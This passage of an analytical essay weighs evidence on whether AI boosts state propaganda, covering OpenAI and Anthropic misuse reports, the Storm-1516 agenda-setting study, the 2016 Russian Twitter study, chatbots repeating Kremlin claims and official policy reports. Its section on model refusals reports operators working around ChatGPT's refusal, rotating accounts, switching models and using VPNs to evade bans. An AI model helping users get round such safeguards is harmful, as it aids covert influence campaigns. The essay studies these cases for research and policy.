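Anthropic comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in its section on surveillance. A Chinese unit that collected intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts, but now consists of one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Adding the unit's previous staffing and output would give a rough measure of uplift. For the influence cases, Anthropic could similarly compare the published output of the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova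 before and after the editor first used Claude. Researchers used that approach to measure DCWeekly's rise in output.

### Same prompt, different accounts

In one of OpenAI's February cases, which it named "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one, which created a small natural experiment on reach. The most popular tweet received over 150,000 views and the least popular received 57.

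The account with the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers and got one view for every four of them, while the account with the least-viewed tweet had 827 followers and got one view for every 15. Differences in follower count therefore explain most of the gap in views, as OpenAI also concluded.

ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so AI could not have caused the gap, and the comparison can't show whether AI-written tweets do better or worse than human-written ones. To find out, investigators would have to compare the two kinds of tweet on the same accounts. OpenAI says that these accounts sometimes posted material its models had not generated, so the data may exist, although another company's model could have written some of that material.

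The case suggests that AI adds little to an operation's reach unless the operation already has large accounts. It also suggests that AI saved little work, since a person could have written seven tweets in a few minutes. The time saved matters only when an operation produces such batches many times a day or in several languages.

The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, which included paid articles, networks of local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. AI can reduce the cost of writing proposals and posts, but it can't do much to reduce the cost of agents or events. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans on the ground.

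### When a model refuses

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan had six elements, including sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which retained five of the six elements.

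The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's planning help, which suggests that this help would have provided little uplift. The user had already worked out the main ideas, and the operators had other resources. According to one of the user's reports, 300 staff worked on such operations in a single province. Other reports described tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that an operator can download and run privately.

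However, the case shows only that the operators could manage without ChatGPT, not without AI altogether. OpenAI does not know whether a person or another model finished the plan. Some of the campaign's cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, though they were apparently not made with OpenAI's tools.

The refusal may have made the campaign slightly worse. Its first hashtag was awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared only in November. A good language model would probably have caught this sooner. But the campaign's posts reached so few people that better Japanese would hardly have mattered. By late November, no video on its YouTube channel had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

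Other operators have moved between models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after OpenAI exposed it and also used other companies' tools to make videos. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

Switching to another model may still leave propagandists worse off. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that two groups of probable Chinese operators had used VPNs to get around its ban on access from China, even though the country's influence strategy favours locally run models. OpenAI could not determine why, but the operators may have found ChatGPT better at writing for Americans.

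Companies could measure this advantage by treating a ban as an experiment. A ban removes access to one model on a known date but leaves the operation's websites online. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a day before the ban, 40 a day for the next two weeks, and 95 a day after that. If nothing else changed, the banned model's uplift over the next best option was 60 articles a day until the operators adapted, and 5 a day afterward. Neither company has reported such a comparison for the cases discussed here. This method would work better for independent websites than for social media accounts, because AI companies share their findings with the platforms, which may remove the accounts at about the same time.

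### Reach ratings in 2026

| OpenAI report | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| February | Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Four, low end |
| February | Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | Four, low end |
| February | Posts for Rybar and other accounts | Three, top end |
| June | Two Chinese groups criticising US technology policy | One |
| August | Promotion of a supposed research institute | Three, low end |
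| October | Russian front organisation in Latin America | Five |
| October | Iranian articles under false names | Four |
| October | Comments by the same Iranian operators | Two |

According to these ratings, some AI-assisted operations did reach people. But in the highest-rated cases, the operators used old methods to get attention, such as pitching articles to editors or setting up front organisations.

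OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose website listed well-known academics. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and make logos, but 34 of a sample of 36 articles on the website were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators chose to copy even though they had access to a model that could have written new articles, so copying was evidently good enough for filling a website with respectable research.

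ChatGPT also had a real advantage over machine translation in this case. One article on the website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", probably because translation software had failed to translate a Slavic word for "traffic light". The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which language models do much better than translation software. More natural English may have made the posts harder to trace, but most still received few views.

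Accounts of this operation sometimes overstate AI's role. The summary above the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says the operators "used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute", complete with papers, but OpenAI had found that its models did not generate the website's articles. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, is more careful in the article itself. She writes that AI helped promote the institute and is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations.

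OpenAI has given its highest rating to an operation that used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian operators who controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Huo (2026) also highlights this use in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, and in most cases the company did not see the operators creating campaign content with its models.

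Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used AI to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, seem to have produced much of the centre's research. Some false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. One of the operation's claimed successes was a fake email from a Peruvian education authority telling schools to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, but propagandists could write such an email long before they had ChatGPT.

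The Iranian case is better evidence that AI might increase propagandists' reach. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped make the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If editors would have rejected the same articles in clumsier English, AI helped the operation reach the outlets' readers.

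Two details weaken this argument. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication. The articles also appeared at an average of about six a month from July 2025 to October 2026, few enough for a freelance editor to have polished. The main advantage of AI may have been secrecy, since the operators did not have to show their drafts to an outsider.

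OpenAI said that these operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age" and that AI made some tasks easier. It also found that, among the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This finding is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale, which places operations in Category Four when mainstream media cover them.

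### Graphika's outside review

Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, reached similar conclusions in *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025). Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed well-documented campaigns and found that producing more content faster had not brought high quality or much reach among real users. They considered earlier fears of more sophisticated and convincing operations largely overstated. Typical flaws included poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures with a watermark still on them. A Chinese network of 11 websites passed off articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as its own but left the CGTN logo on some pictures.

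This is useful support because Graphika does not sell language models and, as a seller of threat intelligence, has little commercial reason to play down the threat. But the review is not fully independent, because it includes one of OpenAI's own cases. It also relies on campaigns that researchers had already exposed. Bad grammar and watermarks help investigators find campaigns, so such a review will contain a lot of both. Image and video tools have also improved since 2025.

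Some of its evidence is less reassuring than its verdict. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-generated narration, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because the videos had few genuine comments. Bots may account for many of the views, but many real viewers never comment. France's agency for countering foreign digital interference also found that CopyCop had become highly visible despite low engagement with its posts. Engagement is easier to count than readership, but low engagement alone doesn't prove that a campaign had no audience.

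### Which way the biases push

Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. This makes AI-assisted propaganda look more sophisticated, and probably more successful, than it usually is. The reports are also biased in the opposite direction, because careless operators are easier to catch than disciplined ones, who may also be better at reaching people. The Iranian users, for example, hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

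The two biases can roughly cancel out or make the published cases badly unrepresentative, depending on their size. Suppose there are 100 clumsy operations, of which 2 reach Category Four or higher, and 20 skilled ones, of which 8 do. If the company catches 30% of the clumsy operations and 5% of the skilled ones, it would expect to catch one that reached Category Four or higher. Suppose it then publishes nine cases, including that one.

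| Invented example | Operations | Category Four or higher | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations using the model | 120 | 10 | 8% |
| Operations the company catches | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| Operations it publishes | 9 | 1 | 11% |

A reader of the published cases would overestimate the success rate, while the company's own investigators would underestimate it. Nobody can correct these estimates in practice, because nobody knows how many operations used OpenAI's models beyond the 30 it reported, or how many similar operations used no AI. A rise in the number of cases could therefore just mean that a company has hired more investigators. Counts of blocked requests don't solve the problem. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of US politicians in the month before the 2024 election, but ordinary users could have made most of them.

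Early disruption lowers the reach ratings, because a company that bans an operation within months can measure only how far the operation had spread by then. This matters most for new websites and accounts, such as those of the French network. Low ratings for such cases may reflect good detection as much as weak propaganda.

Operators' boasts overstate their reach, because staff want to impress their managers and companies want to impress their clients. OpenAI warns that the Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A disappointing figure in an internal report is therefore more believable than an impressive one. For example, the Chinese law enforcement user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

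AI companies also have an incentive to overstate uplift, because describing an operation as sophisticated makes their investigators and models seem more capable. At the same time, they can make their products seem safer by stressing that an operation failed or that the model refused, which gives them a reason to understate harm. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself. The company gave them the lowest possible rating but called them significant because of what they revealed about China's intentions. Outsiders can check some of the posts but not the prompts.

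Anthropic's report also contains a discrepancy that readers can't resolve. Its summary of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study on the United Arab Emirates, Anthropic says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

Neither company can see operators who run downloaded open-weight models on their own computers. The reports therefore understate how many propagandists use AI. They may also miss the most capable ones, because states with technical staff and a strong need for secrecy have the most reason to avoid a foreign company's servers. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe AI systems for profiling people and tailoring propaganda to them at scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign in action, but Anthropic and OpenAI would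 have no record of one if GoLaxy used its own copies of open models.

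## Storm-1516: measuring how far false stories spread

When Linvill and Warren exposed DCWeekly in 2023, they could not tell how much the site had helped each invented story spread. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) have since measured the spread of the stories themselves. Their PNAS paper, *State-sponsored agenda setting*, followed 11 false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story accounted for an average of nearly 8% of all X posts about the couple in the week starting on the day of its release. This is some of the best evidence that a covert operation affected real people, but the study did not test what AI contributed.

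### How the campaign launders a story

The stories came from the Russian campaign that had used DCWeekly. Microsoft later named the campaign Storm-1516. It uses narrative laundering, which hides the origin of a false story by passing it through sources that look more and more respectable. Researchers divide the process into placement, when the story first appears online; layering, when friendlier or more credible outlets repeat it; and integration, when real people repeat it on their own.

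The Cartier story that DCWeekly carried went through all three stages. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* reports that the supposed witness was a woman who claimed to be an intern at the shop, and that large accounts on X and TikTok later amplified the story.

Storm-1516 pays for much of this attention. VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of the campaign's operations. It found that operators first posted stories through throwaway or paid accounts, and a network of pro-Russian figures then amplified them. Warren and colleagues add that the agency did not find widespread use of bots. They also cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer described receiving $100 from a Russian agent to post a fake video about voter fraud. Paying influencers is an ordinary marketing tactic that propagandists could use long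 before generative AI.

The researchers looked for agenda-setting, an effect on what people discuss. A campaign can succeed by this measure without changing anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy, if it gets people to talk more about yachts and jewellery. Warren and colleagues argue that this can be enough to influence policy, because legislators tend to take up subjects their supporters are discussing. While arguing against funding Ukraine, for example, the US congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the false story that Zelenskyy had bought yachts. But she may have opposed the funding anyway, and the study did not measure effects on policy.

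### Counting posts with a telltale word

Each story included a word that hardly anyone had used in connection with Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" or "Bugatti". The researchers did not need to read millions of posts, because a commercial monitoring service could count them:

Story's share = posts mentioning the couple and the story's keyword ÷ all posts mentioning the couple

The stories appeared between July 2023 and December 2024. For each one, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the release week and the four weeks after. They made the same comparison for Google searches, using Google's index of search interest, and for posts that accused Zelenskyy of corruption in any form.

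| Average of 11 stories | X posts with the keyword | X posts alleging corruption | Google searches with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in release week | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Change one week later | +0.9 | −0.6 (not significant) | +2.5 |
| Change two weeks later | +1.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) | +0.8 |

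This design comes unusually close to supplying the missing counterfactual. Thousands of people would not have started discussing Zelenskyy and Cartier in the same week unless someone had invented the story, so the weeks before its release are a believable baseline for what would have happened without the campaign. DCWeekly's increased output in autumn 2023 is harder to interpret because the site might have published more even without AI.

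The average of 7.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 11, but individual stories varied more. All 11 gained attention, and several went from nothing to 5%, 10% or even 20% of the posts about Zelenskyy. In an interview (*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill rounded the average to 8% and said any marketing company would celebrate such a share. X carried about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.6% would be about 40,000 posts in an average week. Unlike the Breakout Scale, this measure gives the size of an operation's effect as well as the places it reached.

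The percentage is large partly because the subject is narrow. A story that makes up 8% of the posts about one foreign leader is a tiny fraction of everything on X. The percentage also measures posts rather than readers. The Kyiv Independent reported that the Bugatti story reached at least 12 million X users, but that figure does not show how many of them paid attention.

### Jokes, bots and forgotten stories

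A keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk a story, so Warren and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify a random sample of 40,000 posts about the couple. The share alleging corruption rose from about 10% to 17% in weeks when a story was released, so the stories added to the accusations instead of just replacing older ones. Only 0.3% of the sample debunked the accusations, even though fact-checkers had examined nearly every story.

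Compared with human coders on 299 posts, the classifier was right 87% of the time when it labelled a post as alleging corruption, but it found only 58% of the posts the humans had labelled that way. Random mistakes would not produce a jump in release weeks, but the researchers acknowledge that the classifier could exaggerate one if it was better at spotting yachts and sports cars than other kinds of alleged corruption. It also saw only the text of each post, so it could have missed a debunking in a picture or a link.

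Bots could have inflated the figures too. The researchers repeated the analysis without the fifth of accounts with the fewest followers and got similar or larger effects. The rise in Google searches is further evidence that real people noticed. That estimate is much less precise, with an interval of about 0.6 to 10 points in the release week. Some of those people were probably checking whether the story was true, so a search is a sign of curiosity rather than belief.

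Selection bias is harder to rule out, because researchers can study only the false stories that somebody has noticed. If Storm-1516 also released stories about Zelenskyy's spending that nobody noticed, the average for all its attempts would be below 7.6 points. The paper's boldest estimate is that the campaign may have accounted for 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the 18 months. That estimate assumes that its other stories, about one a week, did as well as these 11. The measured stories had a modest lasting effect, raising the share of posts alleging corruption by about 10%, or 1 percentage point, over the whole period.

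### The comparison that would isolate AI

All these results compare weeks with a false story to weeks without one, so they capture the combined effect of a scandalous plot, a video, fake news sites, paid influencers and an audience that already disliked Zelenskyy. AI helped with the fake sites, where it rewrote news, and with some of the videos. The Kyiv Independent reported that some stories featured AI-generated videos of false witnesses, and CNN described a deepfake that Linvill linked to the campaign. But VIGINUM notes that the operators sometimes used amateur actors, so the uplift from an AI-generated witness is the difference between how far the story spread and how far it would have spread with an actor.

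Researchers could estimate this by sorting Storm-1516's stories according to whether AI made the central video, then comparing their shares in the release week. The two groups would need similar targets, release dates, paid accounts and, especially, subjects. *Paths to Influence* (2023) describes how ideas that fitted existing conversations found natural audiences, whereas the idea that Russia was doing well in Ukraine was very hard to push. If the operators used AI mostly for weak stories, or saved their actors for the most promising ones, a simple comparison would understate AI's effect.

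Eleven stories are too few to compare those made with AI to those made without it. The uncertainty in the published average implies that the stories' shares had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If six had used AI and five had not, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be roughly 7 points, almost as large as the average effect. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 55 stories in each group, by the formula used above for planning an operator trial. Storm-1516 released at least 65 stories on all subjects during the study period, so even the full set would be too small.

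There is now more material to study. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of 2026. But if AI now makes nearly all the videos, few recent stories made without AI will be available as a baseline.

AI could also help the campaign by letting it release more stories, even if no single story became more successful. Attention to each story mostly disappeared after a week, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. The 11 stories came out about once every seven weeks. Twice as many would have raised the average share of posts alleging corruption by about 2 points instead of 1, if each new story had spread as far as the others. Cheap video makes a faster schedule easier, but the campaign would still have to pay its influencers for every story,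 and their followers might tire of the stories. The count of 1,000 videos is evidence of how much the campaign produced, but no published study appears to have measured how far those videos spread.

### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined an earlier Russian campaign, from before generative AI. It studied 1,496 Americans who answered surveys during the 2016 election and let researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected the posts of everyone these people followed, picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian, and checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their views more.

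They estimate that the campaign put at least one post in the feeds of 32 million Americans. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

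Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they also ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. These limits are fairly tight, although the top of the interval for voting is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. The data were observational and showed only which posts appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person saw.

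The study of the 2016 campaign measured opinions and votes, while the study of Storm-1516 measured topics of conversation. Storm-1516 might have had no more effect on votes than the 2016 campaign, and the 2016 campaign might also have changed what people talked about. The campaigns used different methods too, since Storm-1516 relied on paid influencers and the 2016 campaign used its own fake accounts. The two studies therefore don't show that propaganda failed in 2016 because it lacked AI and succeeded in 2023 because it had it.

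Warren and colleagues argue that studies like this one can understate an operation's effect, because people who never saw the original posts may hear a false story from friends, which shrinks the difference between exposed and unexposed people. This criticism is fair but applies only in part. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure in 2016 came through retweets, so the study captured much of the indirect spread, though it missed people who retold a claim in their own words. Eady and colleagues themselves suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

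### Propaganda in the answers of AI assistants

AI may also spread propaganda to people who ask it questions. Chatbots that search the web can repeat a false claim from a propaganda site to a user who has never heard of the site. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large and found that both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

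| 128 answers from each model | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Share of those answers that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Share of those answers that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all 128 | 20% | 34% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is a better guide to the danger. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. That answer counts towards the 70%, although a careful journalist might have written much the same. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence existed. If every question was asked eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and different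 questions could change the result considerably.

The organisation deliberately built hard questions from data voids, which are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but the 70% failure rate applies only to those questions. The study did not measure how often real users ask anything like them, so it doesn't show how often answers repeat such claims in ordinary use.

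Other choices of questions give very different rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, mixing widely debunked claims with obscure ones from Pravda, a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, almost all in response to the obscure questions. The researchers took this as evidence that the chatbots lacked better sources, and saw little support for the theory that Russia had "groomed" them by flooding the web with text. Both explanations can apply at once, since a propagandist can invent a subject that no one else has written about, as Storm-1516 does.

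The 70% also lacks a baseline. Before chatbots, a person curious about Volnoye would have used a search engine, which might have listed the same Russian sites, and the Global Disinformation Index acknowledges that data voids have always been a problem for search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares the two. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, put 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Compared with ordinary search results, the chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often.

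On these questions, a propagandist would have done worse with people who asked a chatbot than with people who used a search engine, and better with people who relied on an AI summary. The comparison may understate how often search engines mislead people, because NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and a user might click on a false link that appears above an accurate one. The test was small, though, and Google objected that such questions are rare. The test also did not measure whether people believe a single confident answer more readily than a list of links, which could matter more than a modest difference in failure rates.

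NPR asked its questions in English, and language can make a large difference. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. An assistant can cite a source while correcting it, so these figures don't measure how often the assistants repeated propaganda. The rates did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame the way assistants retrieve sources. Latvia's Russian speakers may well fare worse than the English-language tests suggest, but how much worse depends on what they ask. AI companies have that information in their logs, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that they release it in aggregated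 form.

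## How policy reports should weigh each kind of evidence

Few ministers or legislators will read the GPT-3 experiment or the DCWeekly study. They are more likely to read an official report that summarizes such work in a sentence or two, and the summary may make the findings sound stronger or weaker than they are.

### Four official accounts and their sources

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, states in its executive summary that real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread". The underlying chapter is more cautious and says only that there is little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread, or effective relative to human-made content. That is different from having evidence that it is rare. One of the two sources it cites is a Brookings article whose title describes researchers as "still working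 in the dark".

The chapter also cites a figure of about 1% for the AI-generated share of content flagged as misleading on social media. The figure comes from Meta's account of its own platforms during the 2024 elections, so it doesn't cover X, TikTok or Telegram. It probably also misses AI text that nobody recognised. The chapter's wording is accurate, but the summary claims more than the chapter does.

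Two other parts of the same report need care. The first is the claim that AI can match human experts at writing static text. One of the three studies cited for this claim is the GPT-3 experiment, in which the "experts" were covert propagandists whose articles contained typos. The second is the table of experiments, which leaves out the model's name, so a reader in 2026 could easily assume the model was recent.

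A separate table on cyber threats lists influence operations as continuing at "sustained high levels" between 2024 and 2025, but the supporting quotation is a forecast. The table also lists AI as a probable contributor to the trend, because several sources report that operators use AI to scale up. This use doesn't show that operators would have done less without AI.

The EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), publishes a yearly report on foreign information manipulation. In the foreword to the March 2026 edition, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that the use of AI in such incidents has increased "exponentially". EEAS analysts found AI in 147 of the 540 incidents they recorded in 2025, up from 41 incidents the year before. That is a large rise, but two yearly totals can't show that growth is exponential, and some of the increase could come from analysts looking harder for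 AI. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective and not representative. For example, 88% of the content it recorded was on X, partly because X's data is easier to get.

Later in the report, the EEAS says that much of the AI material was low quality, drew little engagement and had limited impact, and gives Storm-1516 as an example. But Warren and colleagues found that 11 of that campaign's earlier false stories accounted, on average, for nearly 8% of X posts about Zelenskyy and his wife in the week each was released. The report may therefore overstate the threat in its foreword and understate it in the passage on impact.

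The figures became less accurate as others repeated them. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine wrote in *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) that all 540 incidents involved AI, three times as many as the year before. That is almost four times the EEAS figure, and anyone who cites the Ukrainian page as an official source will repeat the mistake.

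British officials kept closer to their evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, concludes that conversational AI can persuade people "under controlled conditions" and that its real-world impact remains uncertain. It says further training and prompting matter more for persuasion than a model's size or tailoring messages to individuals, which matches the large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the findings are not an assessment of today's real-world risks.

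One British finding, as summarised in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, is that AI models may not increase belief in misinformation any more than people's own internet searches do. Such a baseline is unusual in this field. The finding is reassuring about people who use a chatbot to look things up, but it is not evidence about covert accounts that start the conversation themselves.

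In Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) cited anonymous sources for a US assessment that the three countries were using AI to "turbocharge" disinformation before the midterms. The article's next paragraph is weaker, reporting that officials feared adversaries could use these tactics on the elections but that it wasn't clear they were doing so. Outsiders can't trace the claim further because some of the sources were discussing analysis that wasn't public. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Bloomberg that AI tools "can help" foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences. Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse reports support that narrower claim.

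### The argument from missing effects

Sceptics argue that if AI gave propagandists a large uplift, people would be able to see the results. Tadepalli makes the fullest version of this argument, which has four premises:

1. In experiments, AI persuades people better than expert humans do.
2. Political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models and have strong reasons to.
3. If the models were as powerful in the real world, elections or online debate would show it.
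4. Elections and online debate show no such effect.

Tadepalli concludes that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world, because experiments make persuasion unusually easy when participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views strongly. Simon likewise names two obstacles outside the laboratory, getting people's attention and changing views they already hold. The evidence for the first is strong, since only about 1% to 2% of people responded to the chatbot campaigns on Meta and by text message. The second is less certain. Many voters have firm views about candidates, yet both writers cite a study in which AI conversations changed candidate preferences in the US, Canada and Poland by more than typical political advertisements do.

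The first premise is sound for text conversations. Linch accepts those experiments but defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention. Under this definition, Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and a typical professional. Linch bases this estimate more on the lack of visible effects than on the experiments, so it can't independently support the sceptics.

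The second premise is true of access but less so of use. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly. But these advertisements used AI for production, whereas the experiments tested live conversation, and only a few campaigns had chatbots text voters. Foreign operators may also be slow to adopt AI, since EEAS analysts detected it in only 27% of the incidents they recorded. The argument that use lags behind access becomes weaker every year, however. Propagandists took up AI translation and image generation quickly, and if they continue to neglect persuasive conversation, the most likely reason is that it isn't worth the effort.

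The third premise depends on the size of the effect. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to its chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would have 17,000 conversations. If 8% of those people changed their minds and stayed persuaded, which is the rough estimate for newer models on one immigration question, the campaign would persuade 1,360 people. Even if all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin among the million voters would move by only 0.27 percentage points.

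The evidence Tadepalli finds most compelling is that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, although Republicans had bought most of the AI advertising. This counts against an effect of several points in the Republicans' favour, but polls that miss by four points can't be used to detect an effect of 0.27 points.

A simple calculation shows how much weight missing effects deserve:

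Updated odds of an uplift = starting odds × (chance of seeing no effect if the uplift exists ÷ chance of seeing no effect if it doesn't)

When researchers find no effect, that is evidence against a large uplift but almost none against a small one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking that a large uplift is as likely as not. If it existed, researchers would have a 70% chance of noticing a clear effect by now, and if it didn't, a 5% chance of a false alarm. Having seen no effect, the reader should multiply the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.95, which lowers the probability of a large uplift from 50% to 24%. Researchers might have only a 6% chance of noticing a small uplift, so the ratio would be 0.94 ÷ 0.95 and the probability would stay at almost exactly 50%.

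One reply to the fourth premise is that successful operations go undetected, and fewer people may now be looking for them. In the introduction to an interview by Jackson and Hendrix, Jackson says the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. This reply is plausible, but it could explain away any lack of evidence. It would be stronger if leaks, court cases or platform takedowns regularly revealed operations that had gained large real audiences unnoticed.

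Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations is also out of date. It comes from OpenAI's first report, in 2024, in which OpenAI rated none of the five operations above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI has since placed several operations in Category Four or Five, but they got most of their reach from methods older than generative AI. The newer ratings therefore weaken the claim that AI-assisted operations always fail, but they don't show that AI made these operations succeed.

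Propaganda can also affect what people discuss or which sources they trust, without changing their opinions. The Storm-1516 study is strong evidence of an effect on discussion, though it did not isolate AI's contribution. Because of this effect, weak persuasion is not enough to conclude that an operation had no effect. This is consistent with Tadepalli's essay, which deals only with the kind of persuasion the experiments measure.

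The evidence for effects on trust is thinner. Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a video that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video was probably AI-generated and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the false claims. Brandt argues that this can lend a story more credibility than any social media post could. To establish uplift, researchers would need to know how many voters saw and believed the AI tools' answers, and how many would have believed the claims if they had seen an ordinary page of search results instead.

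A small effect can decide a close election. An extra 0.27 points would matter in one decided by 0.2 points, and a government has good reason to care about that. The same is true of any other influence worth a quarter of a point, including ordinary advertising. But anyone who makes this argument has given up the claim that AI makes propaganda "far more effective".

### Coordinated AI agents

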